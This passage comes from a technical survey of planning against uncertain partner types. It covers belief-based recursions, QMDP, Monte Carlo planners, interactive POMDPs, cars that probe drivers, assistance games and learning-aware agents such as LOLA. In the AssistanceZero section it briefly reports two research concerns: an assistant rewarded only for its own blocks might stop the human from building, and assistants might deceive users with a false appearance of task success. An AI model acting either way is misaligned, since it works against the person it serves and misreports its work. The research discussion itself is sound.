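To plan further ahead, the ego agent needs a value for every combination of state and belief. Let $B$ be the belief, $a$ the ego agent's action and $b$ the partner's action. Then

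$$V(s,B) = \max_a \sum_\theta B(\theta) \sum_b \pi(b \mid s,\theta)\Big[ r(s,a,b) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a,b)\, V(s', B_b) \Big]$$

where $B_b(\theta) \propto B(\theta)\,\pi(b \mid s,\theta)$ is the belief after the partner does $b$. This is the Bellman equation for a POMDP, the kind of problem to which Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, applied techniques from operations research.

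The ego agent's action changes the next state, which affects how much the partner's next action reveals. The partner's choice will shift the ego agent's belief at a junction where types A and B behave differently, but not at a dead end where both types turn back. The formula needs no extra term to reward gathering information, because information already counts to the extent that it raises later reward.

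HBA's types can depend on the whole history, so its version of the recursion replaces the state and belief with a *projected history* $\hat H$. *Simulation of Attacker Defender Interaction in a Noisy Security Game* (2022) describes this as the history so far with an imagined action added to the end. In the notation used here, the recursion is

$$E(\hat H, a) = \sum_\theta P(\theta \mid \hat H) \sum_b \pi(b \mid \hat H,\theta)\, Q(\hat H,a,b)$$

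$$Q(\hat H,a,b) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a,b)\Big[ r(s,a,b) + \gamma \max_{a'} E\big(\langle \hat H,a,b,s'\rangle, a'\big) \Big]$$

HBA takes the action with the highest $E(H_t,a)$, where $H_t$ is the real history. Since each type responds to the imagined moves, HBA can predict that a single defection would make a trigger partner defect permanently. The planner must also update the type probabilities after the imagined moves. If it kept them fixed at $P(\theta \mid H_t)$, it would still predict how each type would react, but its estimate of an action's value would leave out the benefit of learning the partner's type.

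The two lines refer to each other without end, so a practical program either samples possible futures or stops after a fixed number of steps, as Albrecht and Ramamoorthy note. Stopping early is often necessary because the amount of computation grows so fast. Zhu and Lin (2025), in *Single-Agent Planning in a Multi-Agent System*, count the combinations of ego action, partner type and partner action that a full search must consider at each step. With five actions for each agent and ten partner types, there are 250 combinations at each step and nearly four billion over four steps.

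### Shortcuts that ignore learning

*Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments* (Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling, 1995) introduced QMDP, the best-known shortcut. The planner solves one ordinary MDP for each type, as if the type were known, to get the action values $Q_\theta(s,a)$. During play it takes the action with the highest average value under its current belief, $\sum_\theta B(\theta)\,Q_\theta(s,a)$. Each $Q_\theta(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ and then playing optimally against type $\theta$, so QMDP in effect assumes that all uncertainty about the type will vanish after the current action.

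Suppose the ego agent in the example can also wait, which gives a reward of −0.5 and reveals nothing. QMDP calculates the value of waiting as if the agent will know the partner's type on the next turn and collect 10, so waiting scores 9.5. That is the highest score, so the agent waits. Since its belief has not changed, it makes the same choice every turn and loses 0.5 each time, forever.

Another shortcut is to assume the opposite, that the ego agent will never learn anything more. The planner treats the partner as a fixed mixture of the types, weighted by the current belief, and solves the resulting MDP. It usually updates the belief and solves again after each move, but each plan is computed as if the belief will not change.

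| Planner | Act for A now | Probe | Wait | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full recursion, one probe allowed | 6.7 | 8.0 | 7.5 | Probe |
| QMDP | 6.7 | 9.0 | 9.5 | Wait |
| Belief held fixed | 6.7 | 5.7 | 6.2 | Act for A |

If waiting were not an option, QMDP would choose to probe, but only by luck, because it would give the same score of 9.0 to a probe that revealed nothing.

QMDP's mistake matters less when the partner reveals her intent as she works, because the ego agent then learns it without having to act to find out. *CAPIR* (Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues, 2011) uses essentially the QMDP rule in a game where a person and a computer-controlled dog hunt ghosts in a maze. Only the person can shoot, and the ghosts run away, so the dog has to help corner them. The main difficulty is the number of states. In a maze with 100 positions, two players and three ghosts can be arranged in $100^5$,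 or ten billion, ways. CAPIR therefore treats each ghost as a separate subtask with about a million states and solves each one before the game.

During play, the dog keeps a belief about which ghost the person is after. At each step, it first adjusts this belief for the chance that she has switched ghosts, for instance 20%, then applies Bayes' rule with a softmax model of her moves. In this model, she expects the dog to do its part. The dog then takes the action with the highest average value across the subtasks, weighted by its belief.

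Twenty graduate students played five levels twice, once with this dog and once with a dog controlled by a member of the research team, without knowing which was which. On the first three levels, they rated CAPIR's dog as good as or better than the human-controlled one more than half the time. On the fifth level, teams with CAPIR took only 4.3% longer on average than teams with the human-controlled dog. The fourth level was harder because one natural path led towards all three ghosts at once, so CAPIR's dog needed several turns to work out the target, and the human helper was quicker. CAPIR's rule can hedge between ghosts, but it gives the dog no reason to take actions that would reveal which one the player wants.

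### Searching simulated futures

Macindoe, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez, in *POMCoP*, built a game sidekick that can do this. POMCoP plans over beliefs, so it can choose actions that reveal the player's intention or that hedge against its own uncertainty. It does so with Monte Carlo tree search, which avoids going through every possible future. Each simulation works roughly as follows:

1. Draw a type for the partner at random from the current belief.
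2. Play forward from the present, with the partner acting as that type would.
3. Choose the ego agent's moves by their average return in earlier simulations, plus a bonus for moves that the search has rarely tried.
4. Add up the reward and use it to update the averages along the path.

The search stores its averages by what the ego agent would have observed, which does not include the drawn type. This prevents QMDP's mistake. After an imagined wait, simulations with types A and B reach the same point in the tree, where the ego agent must make the same decision for both, so acting there is still worth only 6.7. After an imagined probe, they mostly reach different points, where the ego agent can make different decisions.

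Plain Monte Carlo search wastes many simulations on poor moves and has trouble looking far ahead. *Combining a Meta-Policy and Monte-Carlo Planning for Scalable Type-Based Reasoning* (Schwartz, Kurniawati and Hutter, 2023) guides the search with policies that the designer already has. Its planner, POTMMCP, also works when the ego agent can't see the full state or its partner's actions. Each sample in the planner's belief therefore contains a possible state, partner type and history of what the partner has seen and done.

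Before play, the program pairs every known policy with every other for 1,000 simulated games and records the average payoffs. From this table it builds a *meta-policy*, which states, for each partner type, how often to use each of the ego agent's own policies. Better-scoring policies get more weight, but the weighting is soft, because the policy that is best from the start of a game may not be best halfway through. During the search, the ego agent picks the move that maximises

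$$Q(h,a) + c\,P(a \mid h)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(h)}}{1+N(h,a)}$$

where $Q(h,a)$ is the average return from action $a$ after observed history $h$, and $N$ counts visits. $P(a \mid h)$ combines the meta-policy's suggestion with a uniform distribution, so no move has probability zero. The constant $c$ controls how much the suggestion matters, and its influence fades as visits accumulate. The chosen policy also supplies an estimate of the return at the end of each simulated path, which saves playing the game out.

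Schwartz and colleagues tested POTMMCP on driving, pursuit and hunting tasks in grid worlds, the largest with four agents and about $10^{14}$ states. The partners followed one of four or five trained policies, all known to the planner. With the same planning time, POTMMCP earned more reward than an adapted version of the previous best planner in every task. With 20 seconds a move, it looked about 13 steps ahead, while the older planner looked about five. In two tasks, POTMMCP matched a baseline that knew the partner's policy from the start and used the best available reply.

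The gains depended on guiding the choice of moves. When the older planner was given only the meta-policy's estimates of return, it did worse than when it finished each simulation with random moves. Some single policies guided the search about as well as the meta-policy, but others were much worse, and there was no obvious way to tell beforehand which would be good. POTMMCP also did well on two of the tasks with 15 possible policies, though the true policy was again always among them.

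### Partners with beliefs of their own

In POTMMCP, a type is a fixed rule for responding to a history. A partner may instead plan under uncertainty, with beliefs about the state and the ego agent. For example, a driver may slow down at a junction because she is unsure whether the other car will give way, not because she intends to stop.

*Interactive POMDPs* include models of the partner, with her beliefs, in the hidden part of the state. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) shows that important properties of ordinary POMDPs carry over, including the convergence of value iteration, the standard way to solve the Bellman equation by repeated updates. But to predict the partner's next move, the ego agent must work out how her belief has changed and what she would plan given that belief.

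Beliefs about beliefs can nest without end, so programs can only approach the optimal solution. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) explains that the computable version stops the nesting at a finite level. The lowest-level agent does not model the others' reasoning and treats their behaviour as part of the environment.

Even a few levels of nesting take a lot of computation. If an agent at each level considers ten models of the other, three levels can require solving up to 1,000 separate planning problems, each a hard POMDP. Sampling reduces the computation but does not change how it grows with depth.

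*Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) makes planning much faster by assuming that the partner reasons as if she could see the whole state. She then needs no belief about the state, so the ego agent can predict her with nested MDPs, in time that grows linearly with the planning horizon and the depth of reasoning. The ego agent still plans with a partial view of the state, and the complete method runs in polynomial time. Its guarantee on return weakens as its predictions of the partner's intention get worse, so it is better suited to partners with good sensors than to those with a blocked view, such as a driver behind a parked lorry.

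### Driving to find out

Traffic gives an ego agent many chances to influence what it observes. According to *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, self-driving cars have traditionally treated other vehicles as moving obstacles, which is safe but makes them defensive and hard to read. In reality, people respond to what the car does, and the paper's thesis is that a car can use these responses to plan more efficient and communicative behaviour. *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* includes the driver's response in the car's optimisation. With $x$ for the current state, $u_R$ for the car's planned actions and $u_H$ for the driver's,

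$$u_R^* = \arg\max_{u_R} R_R\big(x, u_R, u_H^*(x,u_R)\big), \qquad u_H^*(x,u_R) \approx \arg\max_{u_H} R_H(x,u_R,u_H)$$

where $R_R$ and $R_H$ are the car's and the driver's reward functions. A car that plans in this way merges ahead of a driver because it expects her to brake, while one that treats her as an obstacle merges behind her.

The prediction depends on $R_H$, which varies from driver to driver. In *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) therefore have the car plan actions that test the driver's style, such as nudging into her lane. An obliging driver and an assertive one may behave identically while the car stays in its own lane, so the car may not be able to distinguish them by watching alone. If it edges over, the obliging driver may brake while the assertive one holds her speed. The car then uses Bayes' rule, with a softmax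 model of drivers, to update its belief about the driver's style from her reaction.

In simulation and in a user study, Sadigh and colleagues found that active information gathering significantly outperformed passive estimation. This is good evidence that probing improves the estimate of the driver, but a better estimate does not necessarily lead to a better journey. A designer who rewards the car directly for reducing its uncertainty could make it probe too much. In the worked example, a probe at a belief of 0.95 would still reduce uncertainty on average, although no reaction could change what the ego agent does next. On a road, probing also burdens the other driver, and the car will not account for this unless the designer includes it in the reward.

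### Assistance games

In an *assistance game*, a human and an assistant share a single reward function, unlike drivers, who each have their own. Only the human knows the function's parameters, such as the design of the house she wants to build. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to a 2014 paper by Fern and colleagues, who called it a hidden-goal MDP, and a 2016 paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. If the human's policy is fixed, finding the best assistant means solving a POMDP in which her goal is the hidden part of the state. The assistant then has a reason to watch her, to hold back when it is unsure and to do things that clarify what she wants.

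Earlier work on assistance games dealt with about ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw and colleagues built a version of the building game Minecraft with about $10^{400}$ possible goals. A person and an assistant place and break blocks in an 11 × 10 × 10 grid to build a house, but only the person sees the plan. Each block that brings the structure closer to the plan earns the pair 1 point, and each mistake loses them 1.

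The researchers first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that learns directly from rewards, but it barely helped. Most blocks the untrained assistant places are wrong, so it soon learns to build almost nothing. The shared reward also depends on the human's actions, which makes it a noisy training signal. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks worked slightly better, but the researchers warn that this is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the human from building.

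AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. It extends AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go by combining tree search with a neural network that suggests moves and estimates the return. AssistanceZero's network also predicts the human's next action and, for each position in the grid, the probability of each type of block in the finished house. The search uses the action predictions to simulate the human and the block predictions to estimate the reward. The network makes new predictions after every simulated move, so the simulated assistant continues to learn about the goal. The network predicts each position separately, so it can't represent that a wall will be all stone or all wood. But the reward is a sum over positions, so the separate probabilities are enough to calculate the expected reward of placing a block.

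The table shows results on houses that were not in the training set. A program that imitates human builders took the place of the human.

| Assistant | House completed | Human model's building actions | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero without search during play | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

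Switching off the search during play made no real difference to performance, so the advantage over PPO does not come from extra computation at that stage. By the end of training, the network had evidently learned what the search could find.

How well an assistant trained in this way performs depends on its model of the human. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight such models, using 18 recorded sessions with five people. Two of the models were trained by reinforcement learning to build well, and one of these roughly followed the softmax assumption. Both predicted people's actions poorly and built much too fast, finishing at least 99% of the house in ten minutes, whereas people finished 80%. The best imitation model predicted people well but finished only 41%, apparently because its small errors accumulated. The researchers chose a hybrid, piKL, in which a tree search picks moves that earn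 reward while staying close to those of the imitation model. It predicted people almost as well and finished 75%. The assistants trained with the two purely reward-based models did worst overall, which suggests that relying on the softmax model in complex tasks is risky.

Sixteen people then tested the assistant. After a practice round, each built the same house four times, once alone and once each with AssistanceZero, an expert human helper, and an assistant trained to imitate a human helper. The order varied between participants, who were not told who or what was helping them. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they rated AssistanceZero 3.1 on average, compared with 4.0 for the expert and 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed by how it responded to corrections. For example, when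 it had built the walls too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

The study is small and the gap of almost a point to the expert is large, but the result is still striking for a method that most researchers had thought needed too much computation for anything beyond toy problems. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chat assistants in the same way, with one language model playing a user and another judging whether the user's task was completed. They argue that this would encourage the assistant to ask clarifying questions and discourage it from deceiving the user, since a judge given the real task would not reward a false appearance of success. They have not tested this, and its success would depend on how well the simulated user and the judge represent real people.

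### Optimal for the assumed partners

A planner that solves the recursion exactly is Bayes-optimal, but only for the assumed types and prior. Schwartz and colleagues prove that POTMMCP approaches this optimum as the number of simulations grows, if the exploration constant is large enough and every action keeps a positive probability in the search. Their search ignores rewards beyond a certain depth, so it converges to within $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ of the optimum, where $\epsilon$ is the discount at which the search stops. The experiments set $\epsilon$ to 0.01 and $\gamma$ to 0.99, which gives a margin of 1. This is loose unless returns are large. QMDP has no such guarantee, because it would still wait even with more computation.

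The theorem gives the ego agent no guarantee if the types are wrong. Suppose the partner in the worked example reacts to the probe at random. The ego agent expects 8.0 from probing, but it will match her type only half the time and earn 4.0 on average. If its belief of 0.67 was correct, it would have done better to act at once. More search can't fix this, because every simulation makes the same false assumption about how she reacts.

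Zhu and Lin's comparison of 13 planners shows how much this can matter. In their task, one agent (the ego agent) must cross a grid to its goal without colliding with other agents, whose goals it doesn't know. Each type is a possible goal, and the planner assumes that the others head for their goals with occasional random steps. One set of opponents roughly fits this assumption, while the other includes opponents that sometimes chase the ego agent. The table gives the average number of steps to the goal. A run with a collision is counted as taking the maximum number of steps allowed, which is 32 in the smallest grid and 256 in the largest.

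| Opponents | Ignore the others | Cautious rule | Full-width search | Monte Carlo search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, goal-directed | 7.3 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 5.5 |
| 1, sometimes chasing | 12.3 | 5.2 | 5.3 | 6.9 |
| 3, goal-directed | 13.4 | 8.4 | 8.3 | 11.7 |
| 3, sometimes chasing | 20.9 | 11.8 | 13.7 | 18.5 |
| 49, goal-directed | 182.0 | 74.6 | Too slow | 119.3 |
| 49, sometimes chasing | 193.7 | 79.8 | Too slow | 132.9 |

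The *cautious rule* involves almost no inference. The agent rules out any move that could cause a collision on the next step, given all the moves the others might make. From the moves that remain, it picks the one that gives the shortest route. If a nearby agent has stood still for long enough, it treats that agent as an obstacle and goes around it.

Full-width search, which tries every combination of moves to a limited depth, did slightly better than this rule when the opponents fitted the assumption, but individual results varied too much for these small differences to mean much. The cautious rule did better with chasing opponents, by a clear margin when there were three of them. It also won easily with 49 opponents of either kind, because Monte Carlo search could sample only a tiny fraction of the possible futures in the time available.

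Beliefs still helped when the planner was able to use them properly. Against one goal-directed opponent, a planner that held its belief fixed while planning averaged 6.6 steps if it never updated the belief between moves, and 4.8 if it updated and replanned after every move. The cautious rule also relies on assumptions. When all 50 agents followed it, the average rose to 209 steps, compared with 77 for a simpler version that never treats a stationary agent as an obstacle. A goal-directed agent that is stationary has usually reached its goal, but in a crowd of cautious agents it may only be waiting for the others to move.

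## Partners who learn from the agent or model it in return

Cautious agents in a crowd wait for each other because each reacts to what the others have just done. A partner who learns may instead react to everything the ego agent has done since they met. In that case, each of the ego agent's actions earns a reward now and also changes what the partner will do later.

*A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) describes five groups of methods for coping with partners who learn from or model the agent. An algorithm can ignore changes in the partner's behaviour by treating them as noise, forget old observations, prepare responses to particular kinds of partner, learn a model of the partner, or reason about the partner's reasoning. The fixed-share update is a way of forgetting, and interactive POMDPs are a way of reasoning about the partner's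 reasoning.

Some of the earlier guarantees still hold. HBA's forecasts become correct if the partner's learning program is on its list, but a designer can rarely write down a stranger's. Ordinary regret bounds also hold, but they are less informative because they don't account for how the partner would have reacted to different play.

### Steering the partner between episodes

LILI, which Xie, Losey and colleagues introduced in *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (2020), is for partners who keep one strategy throughout an episode and may change it before the next. If $z_i$ is her strategy in episode $i$ and $\tau_i$ is what happened in that episode, the assumption is that

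$$z_{i+1} \sim f(z_i, \tau_i)$$

An encoder reads the ego agent's record of the previous episode and outputs an embedding of the partner's current strategy. From this embedding, a decoder predicts the ego agent's own states and rewards in the current episode, so the method doesn't need the partner's actions. Reinforcement learning maximises the ego agent's reward over many episodes, so the agent learns to steer the partner towards a strategy that brings it reward in later episodes.

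Suppose a robot and a worker each choose aisle A or aisle B every day. The robot earns 3 if it has A to itself, 2 if it has B to itself and 0 if they share. The worker always takes the aisle the robot left free the day before. If she is in A today, a robot that predicts this and maximises today's reward will take B. She then takes A again tomorrow, so the robot earns 2 a day forever, even though its predictions are perfect. A robot that has learned how its choices affect hers goes into A once, earns nothing that day, and has A to itself from then on.

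LILI outperformed the alternatives in several simulated tasks and a real air-hockey game, and it learned to influence the other player. However, it has no guarantee, and its encoder uses only the previous episode. This design doesn't suit a partner who weighs all her past experience equally, because one episode can't show how much experience she already has.

### Anticipating the partner's learning step

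LOLA, from *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2018), uses an explicit model of how the partner learns. Let $\theta$ be a parameter of the ego agent's policy and $\phi$ a parameter of the partner's, with returns $V_e(\theta,\phi)$ and $V_p(\theta,\phi)$. An ordinary gradient learner moves $\theta$ in the direction that raises $V_e$, as if $\phi$ would stay the same. LOLA assumes that the partner is about to take a gradient step of size $\eta$ to raise her own return, and it tries to raise $V_e$ as it will be after that step. This changes the direction to

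$$\frac{\partial V_e}{\partial \theta} + \eta\, \frac{\partial^2 V_p}{\partial \theta\, \partial \phi}\, \frac{\partial V_e}{\partial \phi}$$

The added term is the value of teaching. It equals the effect of $\theta$ on what the partner learns, multiplied by the effect of that learning on the ego agent's return.

The prisoner's dilemma shows how much this term can matter. Keep the earlier payoffs (3 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 5 and 0 when only one player defects), and suppose the partner cooperates with probability $\phi$ in every round. The ego agent defects after she defects, and cooperates with probability $\theta$ after she cooperates. The long-run average payoffs are

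$$V_e = 1 + 4\phi - \theta\phi - \theta\phi^2, \qquad V_p = 1 - \phi + 4\theta\phi - \theta\phi^2$$

If both parameters are 0.5, the ordinary gradient is −0.75, so an ordinary learner will return her cooperation less often. But she learns to cooperate more when the ego agent returns her cooperation more reliably, so LOLA adds a teaching term of $9\eta$ to the gradient. If $\eta$ is above about 0.083, the total is positive and LOLA will return her cooperation more often.

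Foerster and colleagues found that two LOLA agents learned to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma by playing tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, while independent gradient learners did not. LOLA requires the partner's payoffs and learning rule, though it can estimate her current policy from her actions. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, point out the deeper problem that methods that account for the partner's learning often assume she does not do the same. Two LOLA agents each wrongly assume this about the other. This error did not prevent cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but nothing in the method ensures that it never will.

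### Mistakes that a partner never forgives

LILI and LOLA both assume a particular form of learning. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, asked whether an ego agent can do without such assumptions. They measure success by *adaptive regret*. Let $V(\pi,\rho)$ be the ego agent's long-run average payoff when it follows strategy $\pi$ and the partner follows $\rho$, and let $E$ be a list of alternative strategies, called *experts*, such as always playing the same action. Then

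$$R^{\text{adapt}} = \max_{e \in E} V(e,\rho) - V(\pi,\rho)$$

The comparison replays the whole game and lets the partner react to the expert. In the earlier example, where the agent always defects against a partner who copies its last move, ordinary regret is zero but adaptive regret is 2 points a round.

Some partners make zero adaptive regret impossible. In Loftin and Oliehoek's example, the ego agent chooses between two actions and the partner among three. The ego agent earns 2 if their actions match ($a_1$ with $b_1$, or $a_2$ with $b_2$) and 0 if it plays $a_1$ against $b_2$ or $a_2$ against $b_1$. If the partner plays $b_3$, the ego agent earns 1 whichever action it chooses.

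One possible partner plays $b_1$ as long as the ego agent plays $a_1$, and switches to $b_3$ forever if the ego agent ever plays $a_2$. The other plays $b_2$ as long as the ego agent plays $a_2$, and switches to $b_3$ forever if the ego agent ever plays $a_1$. The ego agent can earn 2 a round with either partner by always playing the right action for that partner, but it must choose its first action before seeing anything. If it opens with $a_1$ with probability $p$, it can average at most $2p + (1-p) = 1+p$ with the first partner and $2-p$ with the second. These limits add up to 3, so no strategy can average more than 3/2 with both partners. Choosing the first action by tossing a fair coin and then repeating that action achieves 3/2 with each, so its adaptive regret is 1/2.

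Loftin and Oliehoek note that such *grim-trigger* partners are plausible even in a cooperative task, since a partner might well retreat to a safe, mediocre strategy if the ego agent surprises her early on. A natural next question is what the ego agent can achieve with partners who forgive.

### Two kinds of forgiving partner

A partner is *flexible* if the ego agent can evaluate each expert by trying it for a while, whatever has happened before. Formally, each expert $e$ has a long-run value $\mu_e$, and there are constants $c$ and $r > 1/4$ such that, after any history $h$, following $e$ for $s$ rounds gives

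$$\mathbb{E}\left|\frac{1}{s}\sum_{n=|h|+1}^{|h|+s} u(a_n,b_n) - \mu_e\right| \le c\,s^{-r}$$

where $|h|$ is the number of rounds already played. If $c = 1$ and $r = 1/2$, for example, a trial of 100 rounds estimates the expert's value to within 0.1 on average. The grim-trigger partners are not flexible, because the value of $a_1$ depends on whether the ego agent has already set off the trigger.

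Loftin and Oliehoek report that de Farias and Megiddo's strategic experts algorithm (2003) guarantees no adaptive regret when partners are flexible. The algorithm tries out experts over longer and longer stretches of play, so its estimates become accurate enough to favour the best one.

Some ordinary learners are not flexible, however. In *fictitious play*, a player counts the other's past actions and plays the best response to those frequencies. Suppose the partner uses fictitious play in the game above and receives the same payoffs as the ego agent. If the ego agent plays $a_1$ for 1,000 rounds and then changes to $a_2$, the partner will keep playing $b_1$ until $a_2$ has become the more frequent action. The ego agent earns nothing for about 1,000 rounds and 2 a round after that. If it had played $a_1$ for 10,000 rounds, the wait would be ten times as long. The partner is not flexible because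 no fixed length of trial is always enough.

This can mean forgoing reward for a long time. If matching on the second action gave a reward of 3 instead of 2, an ego agent that had played $a_1$ for 3,000 rounds would have to go without reward for 2,000 rounds before the partner followed. An ego agent that gave up sooner would conclude that $a_2$ was worthless. Poland and Hutter's *follow or explore* algorithm allows the necessary trial to get longer as the game goes on, but only if its length grows more slowly than the fourth root of the elapsed time. With a partner that uses fictitious play, the length can grow in proportion to the elapsed time.

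Loftin and Oliehoek therefore define a weaker condition. A partner is *open-ended* if each expert has a long-run average value that is the same after every history:

$$V(e,\rho \mid h) = \mu_e \quad \text{for all } h$$

She eventually forgives every mistake, but the definition doesn't limit how long this takes. Every flexible partner is open-ended. A partner who uses fictitious play in a fully cooperative game is also open-ended if the experts are constant actions.

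### Why forgiveness is not enough

Their main theorem is that no learning algorithm can guarantee zero adaptive regret with every open-ended partner. For every $N \ge 3$, there is a game with $N$ actions per player and payoffs between 0 and 1 in which, whatever algorithm the ego agent uses, some open-ended partner gives it an adaptive regret of at least

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{N-2}{N} - \delta\right]^2$$

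where $\delta$ can be as close to zero as one likes. The bound is about 0.06 for three actions and 0.32 for ten, and it approaches 1/2 as $N$ grows.

The proof uses a game in which the players earn 1 if they choose the same action and 0 otherwise. Each action has an expert that always plays it. For any given algorithm, Loftin and Oliehoek construct a partner with which the algorithm fails.

Suppose first that the ego agent always settles on one action in the end. Against a partner who plays at random, it has almost certainly settled by some round $\tau$. Of the $N$ actions available, at least one has probability $1/N$ or less of being the one it settles on. The troublesome partner plays at random until round $\tau$. From then on, she matches the ego agent whenever its last action was this unlikely one, and otherwise continues at random. Always playing the unlikely action would earn 1 a round,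 but the ego agent has usually settled on a different action and earns an average of $1/N$. With ten actions, its overall average is at most about 0.2.

An ego agent that never stops switching actions avoids this problem, but a partner who knows its algorithm can still keep its average close to $1/N$. She works out how long the agent is likely to stay with its current action, plays at random for that long, and would match the action from then on if the agent stayed. Every action would therefore earn 1 a round in the long run, but the ego agent nearly always switches before discovering this. She makes her predictions more cautious each time, so that the probability of the agent ever staying past her random play remains below $\delta$. The strategic experts algorithm fails in this way because it never stops exploring.

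An algorithm can also leave it to chance whether it settles. Let $\gamma$ be the probability that it never settles against random play. The first partner then causes a regret of about $(N-2)/N - \gamma$, and the second about $\gamma(N-1)/N$. With ten actions, the larger of these regrets is smallest, at about 0.38, when $\gamma$ is about 0.42. The theorem's bound is a simplified and slightly weaker version of this calculation.

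Loftin and Oliehoek also consider a measure that excuses the ego agent's early mistakes by comparing it with what an expert could earn after the worst possible opening. This removes the regret in the grim-trigger example, but the impossibility result still holds because, with an open-ended partner, the opening does not affect an expert's long-run value.

The theorem rules out a guarantee for all open-ended partners, but it doesn't show that learning fails with typical ones. The partners in its proof know the ego agent's algorithm and always wait slightly longer than it does, which few teammates would do. A partner who uses fictitious play, for example, doesn't try to outwait the ego agent. If the ego agent's algorithm sometimes settles and sometimes doesn't, the partner in the proof may not be computable, meaning that no program could implement it. Whether some computable algorithm can succeed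 with all *computable* open-ended partners is an open question.

### Partners who adapt for a reason

Loftin and Oliehoek conclude that designers should assume something about why the partner adapts. One proposal is *computational rationality*, which assumes that the partner has a belief about the ego agent's strategy and plays the simplest best response to it. If the partner is sure that the ego agent will always play $a_1$, the grim trigger is irrational, because always playing $b_1$ earns just as much and is simpler. If the partner thinks constant $a_1$ and constant $a_2$ are equally likely, adapting is rational because it is worth the extra complexity.

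Loftin and Oliehoek's other proposal limits how deeply the partner reasons. Level-0 players ignore what the other player does. Level-1 players adapt to level-0 players, and each higher level plays a best response to some mixture of the levels below. Assuming a maximum level still allows for complicated learners but may exclude those whose behaviour would not make sense against any plausible ego agent. Loftin and Oliehoek leave finding algorithms with guarantees under either assumption to future work.

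### The grain-of-truth problem

Kalai and Lehrer's theorem implies that play between two Bayesian players approaches a *Nash equilibrium*, in which neither can gain by changing strategy alone, if both play best responses to their beliefs and each player's prior gives positive probability to the other's actual strategy. The condition on priors, called the *grain of truth*, is hard to meet because each player's strategy depends on what it believes about the other.

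The condition does hold for some small sets of strategies. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, give an example in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each strategy in the set cooperates until a certain round, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. A player who believes that the other uses one of these strategies will cooperate until a defection seems likely soon, and then defect forever. This behavior is also a strategy in the set, so when two such players meet, each is right that the other's strategy is in the set.

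Adding tit-for-tat to the set destroys this property. A player who has defected may now want to try cooperating again, in case the other is playing tit-for-tat and will cooperate in return, but no strategy in the set does this. Meulemans and colleagues explain that adding the missing strategy changes the other player's beliefs, so that player's best response may now also be missing from the set. Adding that strategy changes the first player's beliefs, and so on. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large set of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs over the set.

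### Why it looked impossible

Nachbar proved that, in a broad class of repeated games, no set of strategies can meet several natural requirements together. The players must learn to predict each other, and each must have a nearly best response within the set. The set must also stay the same under simple changes such as renaming the actions. For every randomising strategy, it must contain a deterministic one that picks only actions to which the randomising strategy gives some minimum probability.

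Matching pennies shows why these requirements conflict. Two players each show heads or tails, and the first wins if the coins match while the second wins if they differ. Suppose the first player's best response to its beliefs is a deterministic program. The second player could run the same program and show the opposite side. This change is so simple that the resulting strategy should also be in the set, so the first player should learn to predict it and start winning. But the strategy is constructed to beat the first player's program in every round.

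Foster and Young's result concerns games whose payoffs have been shifted by small random real numbers. A rational player of matching pennies randomises only if it values heads and tails exactly equally. With the shifted payoffs, the probability of an exact tie is zero, so neither player randomises. Each player therefore either fails to predict a deterministic opponent or fails to exploit one.

### An oracle that may toss a coin

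Leike and colleagues solved the problem with a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that takes a program, an input and a number $p$. It must answer "yes" if the program outputs 1 on that input with a probability greater than $p$, and "no" if the probability is less than $p$. If the probability equals $p$, the oracle can answer at random.

The programs can also query the oracle, even about themselves. If a program asks whether it is more likely to output 1 than 0 and then does the opposite, a definite answer would always be wrong. The oracle can instead answer yes or no at random with equal probability. The program then outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half, so either answer is allowed.

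The solution takes the set of all strategies that a program with access to this oracle can play, which includes every computable strategy. A Bayesian mixture of all these strategies is itself in the set. So is the best response to it, because a program can use the oracle to choose between two actions $a$ and $b$. Values lie between 0 and 1, and the program asks the oracle about a second program that outputs 1 with probability

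$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[V(a) - V(b) + 1\big]$$

This is greater than one half exactly when $a$ is better. If the actions are equally good, the oracle may answer at random, which is how rational players can randomise in matching pennies.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) explains how this avoids the two impossibility results without contradicting them. The set does not meet Nachbar's condition on deterministic strategies. Foster and Young's argument does not apply because it relies on shifting payoffs by arbitrary real numbers, whereas here the payoffs must be computable. The oracle can also influence the players' beliefs enough to make two actions exactly equal in value.

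### What the solutions prove

Bayesian players with beliefs over this set of strategies approach a Nash equilibrium in a repeated game if they know its rules and payoffs. Leike and colleagues claimed this in 2016, but Wyeth and colleagues supplied the full proof and extended the construction to players with more than two actions.

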